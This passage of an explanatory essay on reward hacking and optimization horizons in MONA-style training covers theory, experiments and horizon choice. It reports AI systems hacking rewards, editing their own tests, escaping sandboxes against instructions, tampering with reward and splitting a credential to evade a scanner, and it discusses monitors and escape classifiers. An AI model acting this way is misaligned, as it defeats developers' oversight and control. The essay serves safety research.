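so one exists if $H$ is less than $L$. Setting M equal to $H$ then works. Longer settings below $L$ might not, since lengthening a horizon partway can make an agent's behavior worse.

In the grid-world example with the camera, the honest route earns its reward at step 4 and the hack needs 11 steps. Without approval, $H$ is 4, so any $M$ from 4 to 10 favors the honest route. With approval from an honest expert, $H$ falls to 1, so any $M$ from 1 to 10 favors the honest route.

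The condition is harder to meet when one agent trains on many tasks with the same M, because M must be long enough for the task that needs the longest horizon but too short for the quickest hack in any task. Suppose one task has $H=2$ and $L=5$, and another has $H=6$ and $L=20$. Each task has suitable values of M, but no single value suits both.

### What widens or narrows the gap

Better approval lowers $H$. In Camera Dropbox, the agent needed a longer horizon as the approval got noisier, while the hack still took the same number of steps. But if the overseer improves its approval by watching the next $k$ steps before scoring, training can reward hacks $k$ steps sooner, and the condition becomes $H \le M < L-k$.

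A commenter on the blog post by Farquhar and colleagues proposed another way to improve approval. Human raters would score each step partly on whether they understand it. A leap they can't follow would then score below several small steps to the same conclusion. This should make approval more trustworthy, though the agent would need more steps to finish.

Larger steps shrink both $H$ and $L$. The table groups the moves of the grid-world example into larger steps, without approval.

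| Moves per step | $H$ | $L$ | Horizons that work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4 | 11 | 4 to 10 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 or 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 1 or 2 |
| 6 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 11 | 1 | 1 | None |

Grouping moves into larger steps can remove a gap between the task and the hack but can't create one, because a task that needs at least as many moves as the hack also needs at least as many steps of any larger size. Larger steps are also harder to judge, so they may raise $H$ again when a task depends on approval.

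Making hacks harder to reach raises $L$ only if the shortest hack gets longer or is removed. Suppose a task has $H=5$ and hacks of 3, 8 and 12 steps. Removing the 12-step hack leaves $L$ at 3, but removing the 3-step hack raises it to 8, which makes $M$ = 5, 6 and 7 safe.

### When a moderate horizon beats a long one

Research on planning with limited data gives some reason to expect that $H$ is often small. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, studied an agent that estimates from data how its environment behaves, then computes the best policy for that estimate. The designers judge the policy with a discount factor $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$, but the agent can use a lower γ to compute it. (The paper calls this the planning horizon. It plays the part of the optimization horizon here, because it sets how much later rewards count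 in choosing the policy.)

They proved that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the agent loses at most

$$\frac{\gamma_{\text{eval}}-\gamma}{(1-\gamma_{\text{eval}})(1-\gamma)}R_{\max} + \frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\log\frac{2|S||A||\Pi_\gamma|}{\delta}}$$

compared with the best policy. $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward, $n$ is the number of samples for each action in each state, and $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. $|\Pi_\gamma|$ counts the policies that could be optimal at γ for some way the environment might behave.

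The first term is bias, the loss from neglecting distant rewards, and it disappears when γ reaches $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$. The second is the loss from overfitting, which means choosing a policy that fits chance patterns in the data. It grows with γ because a far-sighted agent has more policies to choose from and relies on its estimate for more steps. With γ = 0, only the policy that takes the best immediate reward can be optimal (if there are no ties). With 10 states, two actions and γ close to 1, usually at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies can be optimal.

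More data shrinks the second term, so the best γ rises. But the formula is too loose to use for choosing γ. With $\gamma_{\text{eval}}=0.99$ and γ = 0.9, the first term alone is 90 times the largest reward, while no policy can earn more than 100 times that reward in total.

In their experiments, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments with 10 states and two actions, and gave the agent between 5 and 50 short recordings of random behavior. The best γ averaged less than about 0.65, although $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$ was 0.99. By the rule of thumb, that is a horizon of under 3 steps instead of 100. The best γ rose with more data in almost every environment.

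They found the same pattern with a fixed limit on how many steps ahead a program looks. The program, which samples possible futures before each move, played a rock-collecting game whose episodes last hundreds of steps. Among the tested limits of up to 20 steps, an intermediate one worked best, and the best limit increased as the program sampled more futures. Here the program had an accurate simulator, so the errors came from limited sampling.

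Later work supports this. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) found that the number of potentially optimal policies grows gradually with γ, which makes γ a practical way to control overfitting. In *POMRL* (2022), the best γ rose when the agent gave more weight to accurate prior knowledge of its environment. *On shallow planning under partial observability* (2024) extends the analysis of the trade-off between bias and overfitting to agents that can't see the whole state.

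A lower γ can also reduce overfitting in methods that don't plan with an estimated model. The penalty that Amit and colleagues found to be equivalent to a lower γ (if the rewards are also scaled up) is

$$\frac{\gamma_{\text{eval}}-\gamma}{2\gamma}\,\hat V(s)^2,$$

where $\hat V(s)$ is the predicted value of a state. Large predictions therefore need stronger support from the data. In 4×4 grids, a lower γ helped most when data was scarce, covered the states evenly, and came from an agent that moved slowly between different parts of the grid.

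They also trained simulated robots on at most 200,000 steps of experience and scored them without discounting. With all 200,000 steps, γ of about 0.99 worked best. With less data, lower values generally did better, such as γ = 0.8 for a four-legged walker. Lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.8 shortens the rule-of-thumb horizon from 100 steps to 5.

### Why overfitting is not reward misspecification

We can infer little about $L$ from these results, because in all of them the reward was what the designers wanted. Farquhar and colleagues likewise distinguish overfitting, where what an agent learned fails to carry over to the situations where people use it, from reward hacking, which can occur even if everything carries over perfectly.

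More data reduces overfitting, so the best horizon for the measured reward gets longer. But if the reward has a flaw, more data only helps the agent exploit it. In Camera Dropbox, value iteration used the exact rules of the grid, so there was nothing to overfit, but agents with long horizons still blocked the camera.

The standard test for overfitting would also miss a hack. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues chose γ by cross-validation, which computes a policy from part of the data and scores it on the rest. This came close to the best fixed γ for each amount of data. But if the reward is flawed, the held-out data has the same flaw, so a policy that hacks the reward scores well there too. To detect the hack, a designer would need a separate score that the hack can't raise.

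A remedy for overfitting may not help against hacking. In the small grids, Amit and colleagues kept γ high, added a penalty on large parameters, and got gains similar to those from lowering γ. A developer with too little data could therefore use the penalty and keep the long horizon, but the agent would still earn more reward by blocking the camera.

*On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) comes closer to the problem of a wrong reward. Its agent infers the reward from an expert's behavior, and the number of policies it has to consider again grows with the discount factor. But the errors in the inferred reward come from having too few demonstrations, and they shrink as the expert provides more. If a coding agent can edit its own tests, its reward remains flawed no matter how many episodes it completes.

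### How often a short look-ahead is enough

Even without overfitting, many tasks may need little exact look-ahead. In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) analyzed 155 deterministic game environments with episodes of 10 to 200 steps. For every action in every state, they calculated the average return from taking that action and then acting at random until the episode ended. Always choosing the action with the highest average was optimal in 104 of the environments.

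PPO found an optimal policy within 5 million steps in 95 of the environments. Of those, 80 had this property, compared with 24 of the 60 where PPO failed.

Some of the remaining environments need a few steps of exact search first. Laidlaw and colleagues consider an algorithm that tries every sequence of $k$ actions, then completes each sequence $m$ times at random. If there are $A$ actions to choose from at each step, they define the effective horizon as the smallest value of

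$$k + \log_A m$$

that is likely to find an optimal policy. For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, it is at most 10.2. Bounds based on this measure differed from the amount of training PPO actually needed by a median factor of 31.

This is encouraging for approval, because random play is a very crude guide to the future but was often good enough. But the effective horizon isn't the same as M, because the random completions run to the end of the episode and so include rewards far outside the $k$ steps. Using them as approval would be a form of outcome leakage, though the first steps of a hack would get little credit if random play couldn't finish it.

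Laidlaw and colleagues illustrate the difference with a task that rewards every correct action. If all the rewards move to the end of the episode, the effective horizon stays almost the same, but a window that ignores later rewards must now cover the whole episode. Bounds based on such windows were off from the amount of training PPO needed by a median factor of about 110,000. So looking one step ahead is often enough if something supplies information about the future, but otherwise it is much too short.

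Some tasks also tolerate a short horizon better than others. *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning* (Jiang, Singh and Tewari) identifies properties of a task's rewards and dynamics that limit the loss from planning over a short horizon, even when the agent's model is accurate.

### Reasons to doubt that a gap will last

In Camera Dropbox, a larger grid lengthened both the task and the hack, which can still leave a gap between them. That gap may be harder to keep in software tasks, because weakening a test file can take as few steps in a huge project as in a small one, so $L$ may stay the same while the work gets longer. $H$ can also stay at 1, but only if the overseer can still tell which steps help a project of that size.

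Research and strategy are harder cases because their value may only appear late. Suppose an agent chooses between two experiments at step 5, and the results at step 200 show which was better. If nobody can judge the choice in advance, $H$ is 196, and almost any hack will need a shorter horizon. If a pilot study at step 20 gives a good indication, $H$ falls to 16. A middle horizon is most useful for work whose quality becomes clear partway through.

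An overseer would probably have rejected AlphaGo's Move 37 in advance. With a longer window, the overseer would judge the position M moves later, when the advantage might be easier to see. Nobody has measured how many more moves experts would have needed to see before recognizing the advantage, so $H$ for this move could be anything up to the rest of the game.

A horizon long enough for a surprising but useful strategy to pay off would also be long enough for a baffling hack that takes the same time, because strategies are limited only by how long they take to pay off, regardless of whether they are good. The designers of an agent that runs a company's finances would have to accept both kinds of surprise or neither, unless the overseer could tell them apart at the end of the horizon.

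This doesn't limit a myopic agent to what its overseer could do. In a reply under the blog post, a member of the MONA team noted that scores on the trusted measure rose during MONA training in both language-model tasks, and took this as evidence that the agent found useful actions its overseer wouldn't have chosen. The evidence from the coding task is weaker, because the team told the agent in its prompt that it was a bad programmer, to leave room for improvement, and didn't handicap the overseer in this way. Some of the feedback also came from running the tests and checking the loan decisions, not from the overseer's foresight.

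More capable agents could narrow the gap between $H$ and $L$. They may fit a hack into fewer steps, for example by writing a script, which lowers $L$. They may also propose honest steps that fewer overseers can follow, which raises $H$. If the results on overfitting carry over, agents with better knowledge of their environment will also gain more measured reward from long horizons, which gives developers a reason to lengthen $M$ as hacks get shorter. Stronger overseers could offset some of this by keeping approval accurate.

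### What middle settings have kept so far

| Environment | Horizons compared | Useful work | Hacking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Camera Dropbox, exact approval | 1 to 50 steps | Good from M = 1 | None at M = 1, more common at longer horizons |
| Camera Dropbox, noisy approval | 1 to 50 steps | Needs a longer horizon | None at a well-chosen middle horizon |
| Camera Dropbox, no approval | 1 to 50 steps | Needs a longer horizon | Less than with very noisy approval |
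| Test writing and loan decisions | 1 and 2 steps | Good at M = 1 | Only at M = 2 |
| CollabLLM, document editing | 2 to 4 turns, and immediate rewards | Generally better with longer windows | Not measured |
| OpenAI Five | About 6 and 14 minutes of play | Little gain from the longer horizon | Not measured |

Only Camera Dropbox with noisy approval clearly shows a middle horizon keeping most of both benefits. With exact approval, M = 1 already kept them, and the two-step tasks have no middle horizon to test. CollabLLM and OpenAI Five suggest that a moderate horizon can capture much of the performance, but they can't show whether it prevents hacks. The case for a gap in language-model agents therefore rests on one small grid world and on theory about rewards that designers could trust.

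### An experiment that would measure both horizons

A better experiment would measure $H$ and $L$ on the same tasks with the same language model. The tasks could be software repairs of about 30 steps, with one command or file edit per step. Visible tests would supply the reward when the agent submits its work. Hidden tests, run where the agent can't reach them, would measure how much useful work it did.

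The experiment needs three sets of tasks. In two of them, the researchers would plant an exploit of known length. The grader would accept any submission after the agent had entered a series of unlock commands that honest work never requires. Each command would return a code needed for the next, but only after the step ended, so a script couldn't run several commands in one step. With 3 or 15 commands plus the submission, $L$ would be 4 or 16, provided the researchers had closed any shorter exploits. The third set would contain ordinary repair tasks not chosen for being easy to hack, as another commenter under the blog post requested.

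The researchers would train the same starting model with windows of M = 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps and with the full episode, using γ = 1 and no value estimate beyond the window. They would repeat this with approval from a strong overseer, with approval from a weak one, and without approval. The overseers would score each step before seeing its results. Each of the three task sets would have separate runs, so that an agent couldn't learn a short exploit in one set and try it in another. With five random seeds for each combination, this comes to 270 training runs.

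Before training on the planted sets, the researchers would show the model enough examples that it attempts the exploit in about 5% of episodes, because they can't tell whether training rewards a hack that the model never tries. If the theory is right, that rate should stay level or fall when M is below $L$, and rise when M reaches $L$. With 1,000 test episodes per run, chance alone would typically move a 5% rate by about 0.7 percentage points, so a real rise would be easy to see. Differences between seeds would show how much the result depends on chance in training.

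For each overseer, the measured $H$ would be the shortest horizon at which the agent passes at least 90% as many hidden tests as the best agent that doesn't hack. The measured $L$ would be the shortest horizon at which training makes hacking more common. On the ordinary tasks, reviewers would look for hacks wherever the visible and hidden scores diverged. The overseer should also attempt the tasks itself, because a myopic agent that does no better than its overseer has gained little from training.

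If hacking began near M = 4 and M = 16 on the planted sets, the experiment would confirm that setup length predicts when hacks appear. The ordinary tasks would show whether a horizon can separate useful work from hacking in practice. If agents on those tasks needed M = 8 to do good work with a realistic overseer but learned hacks at M = 2, no horizon would produce good work without hacking, and the developers would have to improve the approval or fix the grader first.

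The MONA team tried more realistic settings at the start of its project but had trouble getting even ordinary multi-step reinforcement learning to work on language models. A team member said in the discussion under the blog post that they expected this to be more feasible now.

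## How should the horizon be set for a particular task?

A designer can first decide how much the agent may do in one step, then compare horizons by how useful the trained agent would be and how much harm its undetected reward hacks would do. A long horizon is usually better if people can trust the outcome measure. If they can't, and a missed hack would do serious harm, a one-step horizon (M = 1) is better. The hard part is estimating how likely hacking is at each horizon.

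### Choosing the step

Farquhar and colleagues say a step should be the largest unit that the overseer can evaluate accurately, but safely smaller than any single act that could do unacceptable harm. Most environments have a natural unit to start from, such as one turn of dialogue or one request to a website.

For an agent that uses a computer, a single click is probably too small a step. In the discussion under the blog post by Farquhar and colleagues, Shah suggested letting each step cover perhaps 100 such actions. A job of 2,000 clicks would then need 20 judgements instead of 2,000. But preventing harm may require shorter steps. If the agent can send a large payment in 12 clicks, a 100-click step could include several, and even training with M = 1 could reward them. The designer would have to cut the step to fewer than 12 clicks or remove the agent's access to payments. Farquhar and colleagues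 consider such restrictions sensible, but warn that a safe set of actions is hard to define because the real world usually offers many ways to do the same thing.

Overseers can judge larger steps if they have help. A commenter under the blog post proposed that AI debaters argue over which of two steps is better. A debater might point out, for example, that an insightful-sounding step only rephrases a sentence from 50,000 tokens earlier. However, debate would not increase the number of clicks a harmful act takes.

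### Three things to estimate

The designer next needs to know how well the overseer predicts usefulness. One way to find out is to show the overseer pairs of possible next steps from old tasks, without their results, and count how often it prefers the step that turned out better on a trusted measure, where guessing would score 50%. Serious mistakes should count for more than small ones, since an overseer can be poor at ranking ordinary moves and still reject disastrous ones. The old tasks' outcomes don't leak into training as long as the designer uses them only to audit the overseer, not to tune it.

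The second estimate is how far to trust the outcome measure. Developers can carefully review a sample of high-scoring work to see how often the score is wrong. Such errors may not be rare. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month in April 2026, and flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks. The company also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed flags from its automated monitors as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training.

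The third is how much harm a missed hack would do. The harm is limited if the developer can repair the damage. Farquhar and colleagues list what a repair requires. Someone has to notice the bad behavior, and the designers have to find a fix that doesn't break the agent and be able to switch the agent off and replace it, all before it does serious harm.

The harm from a hack may also spread beyond the task if the hack teaches the model a general habit, even when the task is only a practice exercise. Anthropic deliberately trained a large model on 80 real environments that earlier models had hacked or that reviewers had found to be hackable. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox (the closed environment meant to contain it), attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. None of the other models Anthropic tested, including the same model before this training,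 misbehaved to the same degree.

### A simple decision rule

For each horizon, let $U(M)$ be the usefulness of the trained agent's work on a trusted measure, $p(M)$ the probability that it hacks a task without anyone noticing, and $C$ the cost of one such hack. The designer chooses the M with the highest value of

$$U(M) - p(M)\,C.$$

The numbers in this table are invented. Usefulness runs from 0 to 1, and a cost of 1 means one missed hack cancels the value of one perfectly completed task.

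| M | Usefulness | Hacking probability | Net value, cost 1 | Net value, cost 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.78 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.70 | −3.10 |

The best choice is M = 5 if the cost is 1 and M = 1 if it is 20. More generally, M = 10 is best if the cost is below about 0.56, M = 5 is best from there up to 10, and M = 1 is best above 10. So the designer needs only a good idea of which range the cost falls in, not a precise figure.

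The table leaves out one-step hacks, which M = 1 doesn't prevent. If these hacks are equally likely at every horizon, they lower all the net values by the same amount and don't change which M is best. But if a hack's harm is 20 and the chance of a one-step hack is 5%, the net value at M = 1 falls from 0.60 to −0.40, and it would be better not to train the agent for this task at all.

### When the hacking probability is unknown

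A designer who doesn't know $p$ can calculate how low it must be to justify a larger M. Moving from M = 1 to M = 5 gains 0.20 in usefulness. If a hack does harm of 20 on the same scale, the move is worthwhile only if the hacking probability at M = 5 is below 0.20/20, or 1%.

Testing can sometimes show that an agent rarely hacks its tasks. If it hacked 1% of them, the chance of seeing no hacks in 300 independent tasks would be about 5%, so 300 clean tasks are fairly good evidence that the rate is lower. But this assumes that the reviewers recognize every hack. If they recognize only one in ten, they need about 3,000 clean tasks for equally strong evidence. If they can't recognize a certain kind of hack at all, no amount of testing will rule it out, and Farquhar and colleagues designed MONA for this case.

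Relying on a best guess can also lead to the wrong horizon. Suppose the designer is 90% confident that the hacking probability at M = 5 is 2%, but thinks there is a 10% chance that it is 50%, because training might turn the hack into the agent's usual behavior. The average is then 6.8%, and M = 5 beats M = 1 only if the cost is below about 3, compared with 10 before. A small chance of being badly wrong can matter more than the best guess, and it matters most for long horizons, where people know least about what the agent might find.

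Better measurements during training might narrow the range. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. A designer could use a similar framework in short runs at several horizons to see whether hacking is starting to become more common. This would again work only for hacks that someone knows how to measure.

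### Proofs, software and open-ended work

Proving theorems with a formal checker, a program that verifies every step of a proof, is the task best suited to a long horizon. The checker accepts only valid proofs, however baffling they are to people, much as a baffling move in Go is good if it wins. A short horizon would be a disadvantage here, because an overseer would have to predict which intermediate results will eventually lead to a proof.

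This holds only if someone else fixes the statement to be proved. If the agent first translates a claim from English into formal language, it could slip in contradictory assumptions, which would let it prove anything. This is the same hack as writing trivial tests. The designer could score the translation separately, giving it no credit for the proof's success, and use a full horizon for the proof itself.

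An agent can also reach a trustworthy result by unacceptable means. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that found a real improvement in a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The company had told it to post its results only internally on Slack, but it spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox so that it could follow the contest's rules and also post them publicly on GitHub. A theorem-proving agent with a long horizon should therefore work in a closed environment with little to exploit outside the proof itself.

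The horizon is harder to choose for software judged by incomplete tests. Passing the tests is some evidence of good work, and an experienced reviewer can often tell whether a small change will help, so M = 1 with such a reviewer is a reasonable start. Lengthening the horizon makes sense if the agent keeps missing useful preparatory work, and if hidden tests and code review show no new hacks. This can only succeed if the useful work needs a shorter horizon than the quickest hack. Anthropic's experiment is a reason to treat a missed hack as more harmful than it may seem when people review all the code before anyone uses it.

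Open-ended research and business tasks have the weakest outcome measures. A company can measure profit accurately, but profit doesn't include harm to people outside the company. The quality of a research program may not be clear for years. Overseers also predict poorly on these tasks, so M = 1 may give up a lot of useful work. It still has an advantage over training on the final result because, as the commenter who proposed the debates argued, a person is probably easier to fool about the end result of a weeks-long task than about a single step. Developers can also spend heavily on approval for important steps, because the scoring happens during training and doesn't have to be fast. If M = 1 still doesn't produce useful work, people could make the main decisions themselves and give the agent only the parts whose results they can check.

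| Task | Outcome measure | Overseer's foresight | Cost of a missed hack | Starting point |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proving a fixed statement | Reliable | Poor for long proofs | Low in a closed environment | Full horizon |
| Software with incomplete tests | Partly reliable | Good for small changes | Moderate, or high if the habit spreads | M = 1, longer if hidden tests support it |
| Open-ended research or business | Late or incomplete | Often poor | Possibly very high | M = 1 with expensive approval |

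### Letting the horizon vary

One model can train on all three kinds of task with a different horizon for each, because the algorithm calculates credit separately for each episode. Researchers have also built methods that choose the horizon automatically, but to improve performance rather than safety.

The best horizon depends on the task. In grid-world experiments, *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* found that discount factors with rule-of-thumb horizons of 16 to 32 steps worked best for collecting scattered items, while 128 steps worked best in a four-room task with one large prize that disappeared after a time limit. Its method learns a separate value function for each of several discount factors, and a small network sets their weights in each state. It adapted to three tasks in a row, although in the last one only four of the ten runs settled on one of the better discount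 factors. *Q($\gamma_H$)* (2026) also mixes value functions with different discount factors, weighting them by a measure of confidence in each state.

Other methods learn a single discount factor that changes from state to state. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives a theoretical justification for letting it depend on both state and action, and even exceed 1, which would give later rewards more weight than earlier ones. In *AdaGamma*, Wang, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a network to set the discount factor between 0.9 and 0.999. They found that a simple approach fails because the network can reduce its prediction errors by making the future count for less, so they instead trained it to make one-step estimates match returns measured over several steps.

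Wang and colleagues included a safety benchmark in which a simulated robot must reach goals while avoiding hazards. With one standard algorithm, the average safety cost fell from 52.5 with a fixed discount factor to 29.4 with the learned one, while the reward stayed about the same. The results varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 41 and 19. The benchmark measured contact with known hazards, not reward hacking, and even the lowest discount factor gave a horizon of about 10 steps. There is no known test of whether an adaptive horizon prevents reward hacking.

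Learning the horizon from reward could easily make reward hacking worse. The network that sets the weights in *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* is trained on prediction errors calculated with γ = 1, so its target is the full undiscounted return. In the grid world with the camera, choosing the horizon M to maximize total measured reward would give at least 11 steps, which is long enough for the agent to learn the hack.

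In a safer version, the designer would set the horizon for each kind of step before training. In the coding exercise, the discount factor could be 0 while the agent writes tests and 1 while it writes the program. The program's score would then never reinforce the choice of tests, but early work on the program could still get credit for the finished result. The agent must not be able to influence which setting applies, or it might learn to do the work of one phase in another.

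### Advice from 2025 and practice in 2026

In the discussion under the MONA team's blog post, Shah said the team advised trying monitoring and patching before MONA because in early 2025 there wasn't much serious reward hacking, let alone the multi-step kind. Even then, the paper warned developers who use a monitor's judgement as part of the reward not to train over the full horizon unless they can tolerate an agent that hides its reasoning. It compares training against a weak monitor to using a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive.

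By late 2026, Shah's reason no longer held. Anthropic rolled back three days of training on one model in February after finding signs of reward hacking, and says that by spring, hacks and faulty environments were appearing faster than it could filter or fix them. OpenAI described a model that was trying to get other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a scanner blocked it for using a login credential, it split the credential into two disguised pieces and rejoined them when the program ran. Farquhar and colleagues had imagined a very similar case, in which an agent compressed its malicious code to get past a scanner. OpenAI doesn't say whether its model learned to evade the scanner in training.

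Both companies responded with more monitoring and patching. OpenAI paused access to the model, built new tests from the failures, and added a monitor that reviews the whole course of a task and can stop it. In August, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning runs were on hold, and that the company was adding monitoring, stronger isolation and environments with fewer weaknesses to exploit. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that new tools would alert OpenAI's safety staff within 30 minutes of worrying activity and pause the model if nobody resolved the alert in that time. Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks and added a classifier that detects attempts to escape. To address the danger in the antibiotic comparison, it designed the classifier to avoid rewarding the model for evading it.

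Neither company mentions a shorter optimization horizon in its own account. Anthropic removed or repaired environments with flawed rewards, which changes the outcomes a model is trained on but not how far back those outcomes reinforce its actions. As of early December 2026, no developer is known to have reported limiting either the horizon or the general use of outcome rewards for safety reasons, though companies publish few details of their training. By then, the core MONA team had moved on to other work.

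It is also unclear how much a shorter horizon would change a commercial model. Google DeepMind researchers found that most safety-relevant properties of its Gemini models seemed to come from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers), not from reinforcement learning. They caution that this may not apply to other models or to future versions of Gemini. Anthropic, by contrast, found that flawed reinforcement learning environments contribute disproportionately to misaligned behavior. If that is true of a developer's own models, it would be worth testing different horizons alongside better monitoring, starting with the tasks whose outcomes are easiest to fake.
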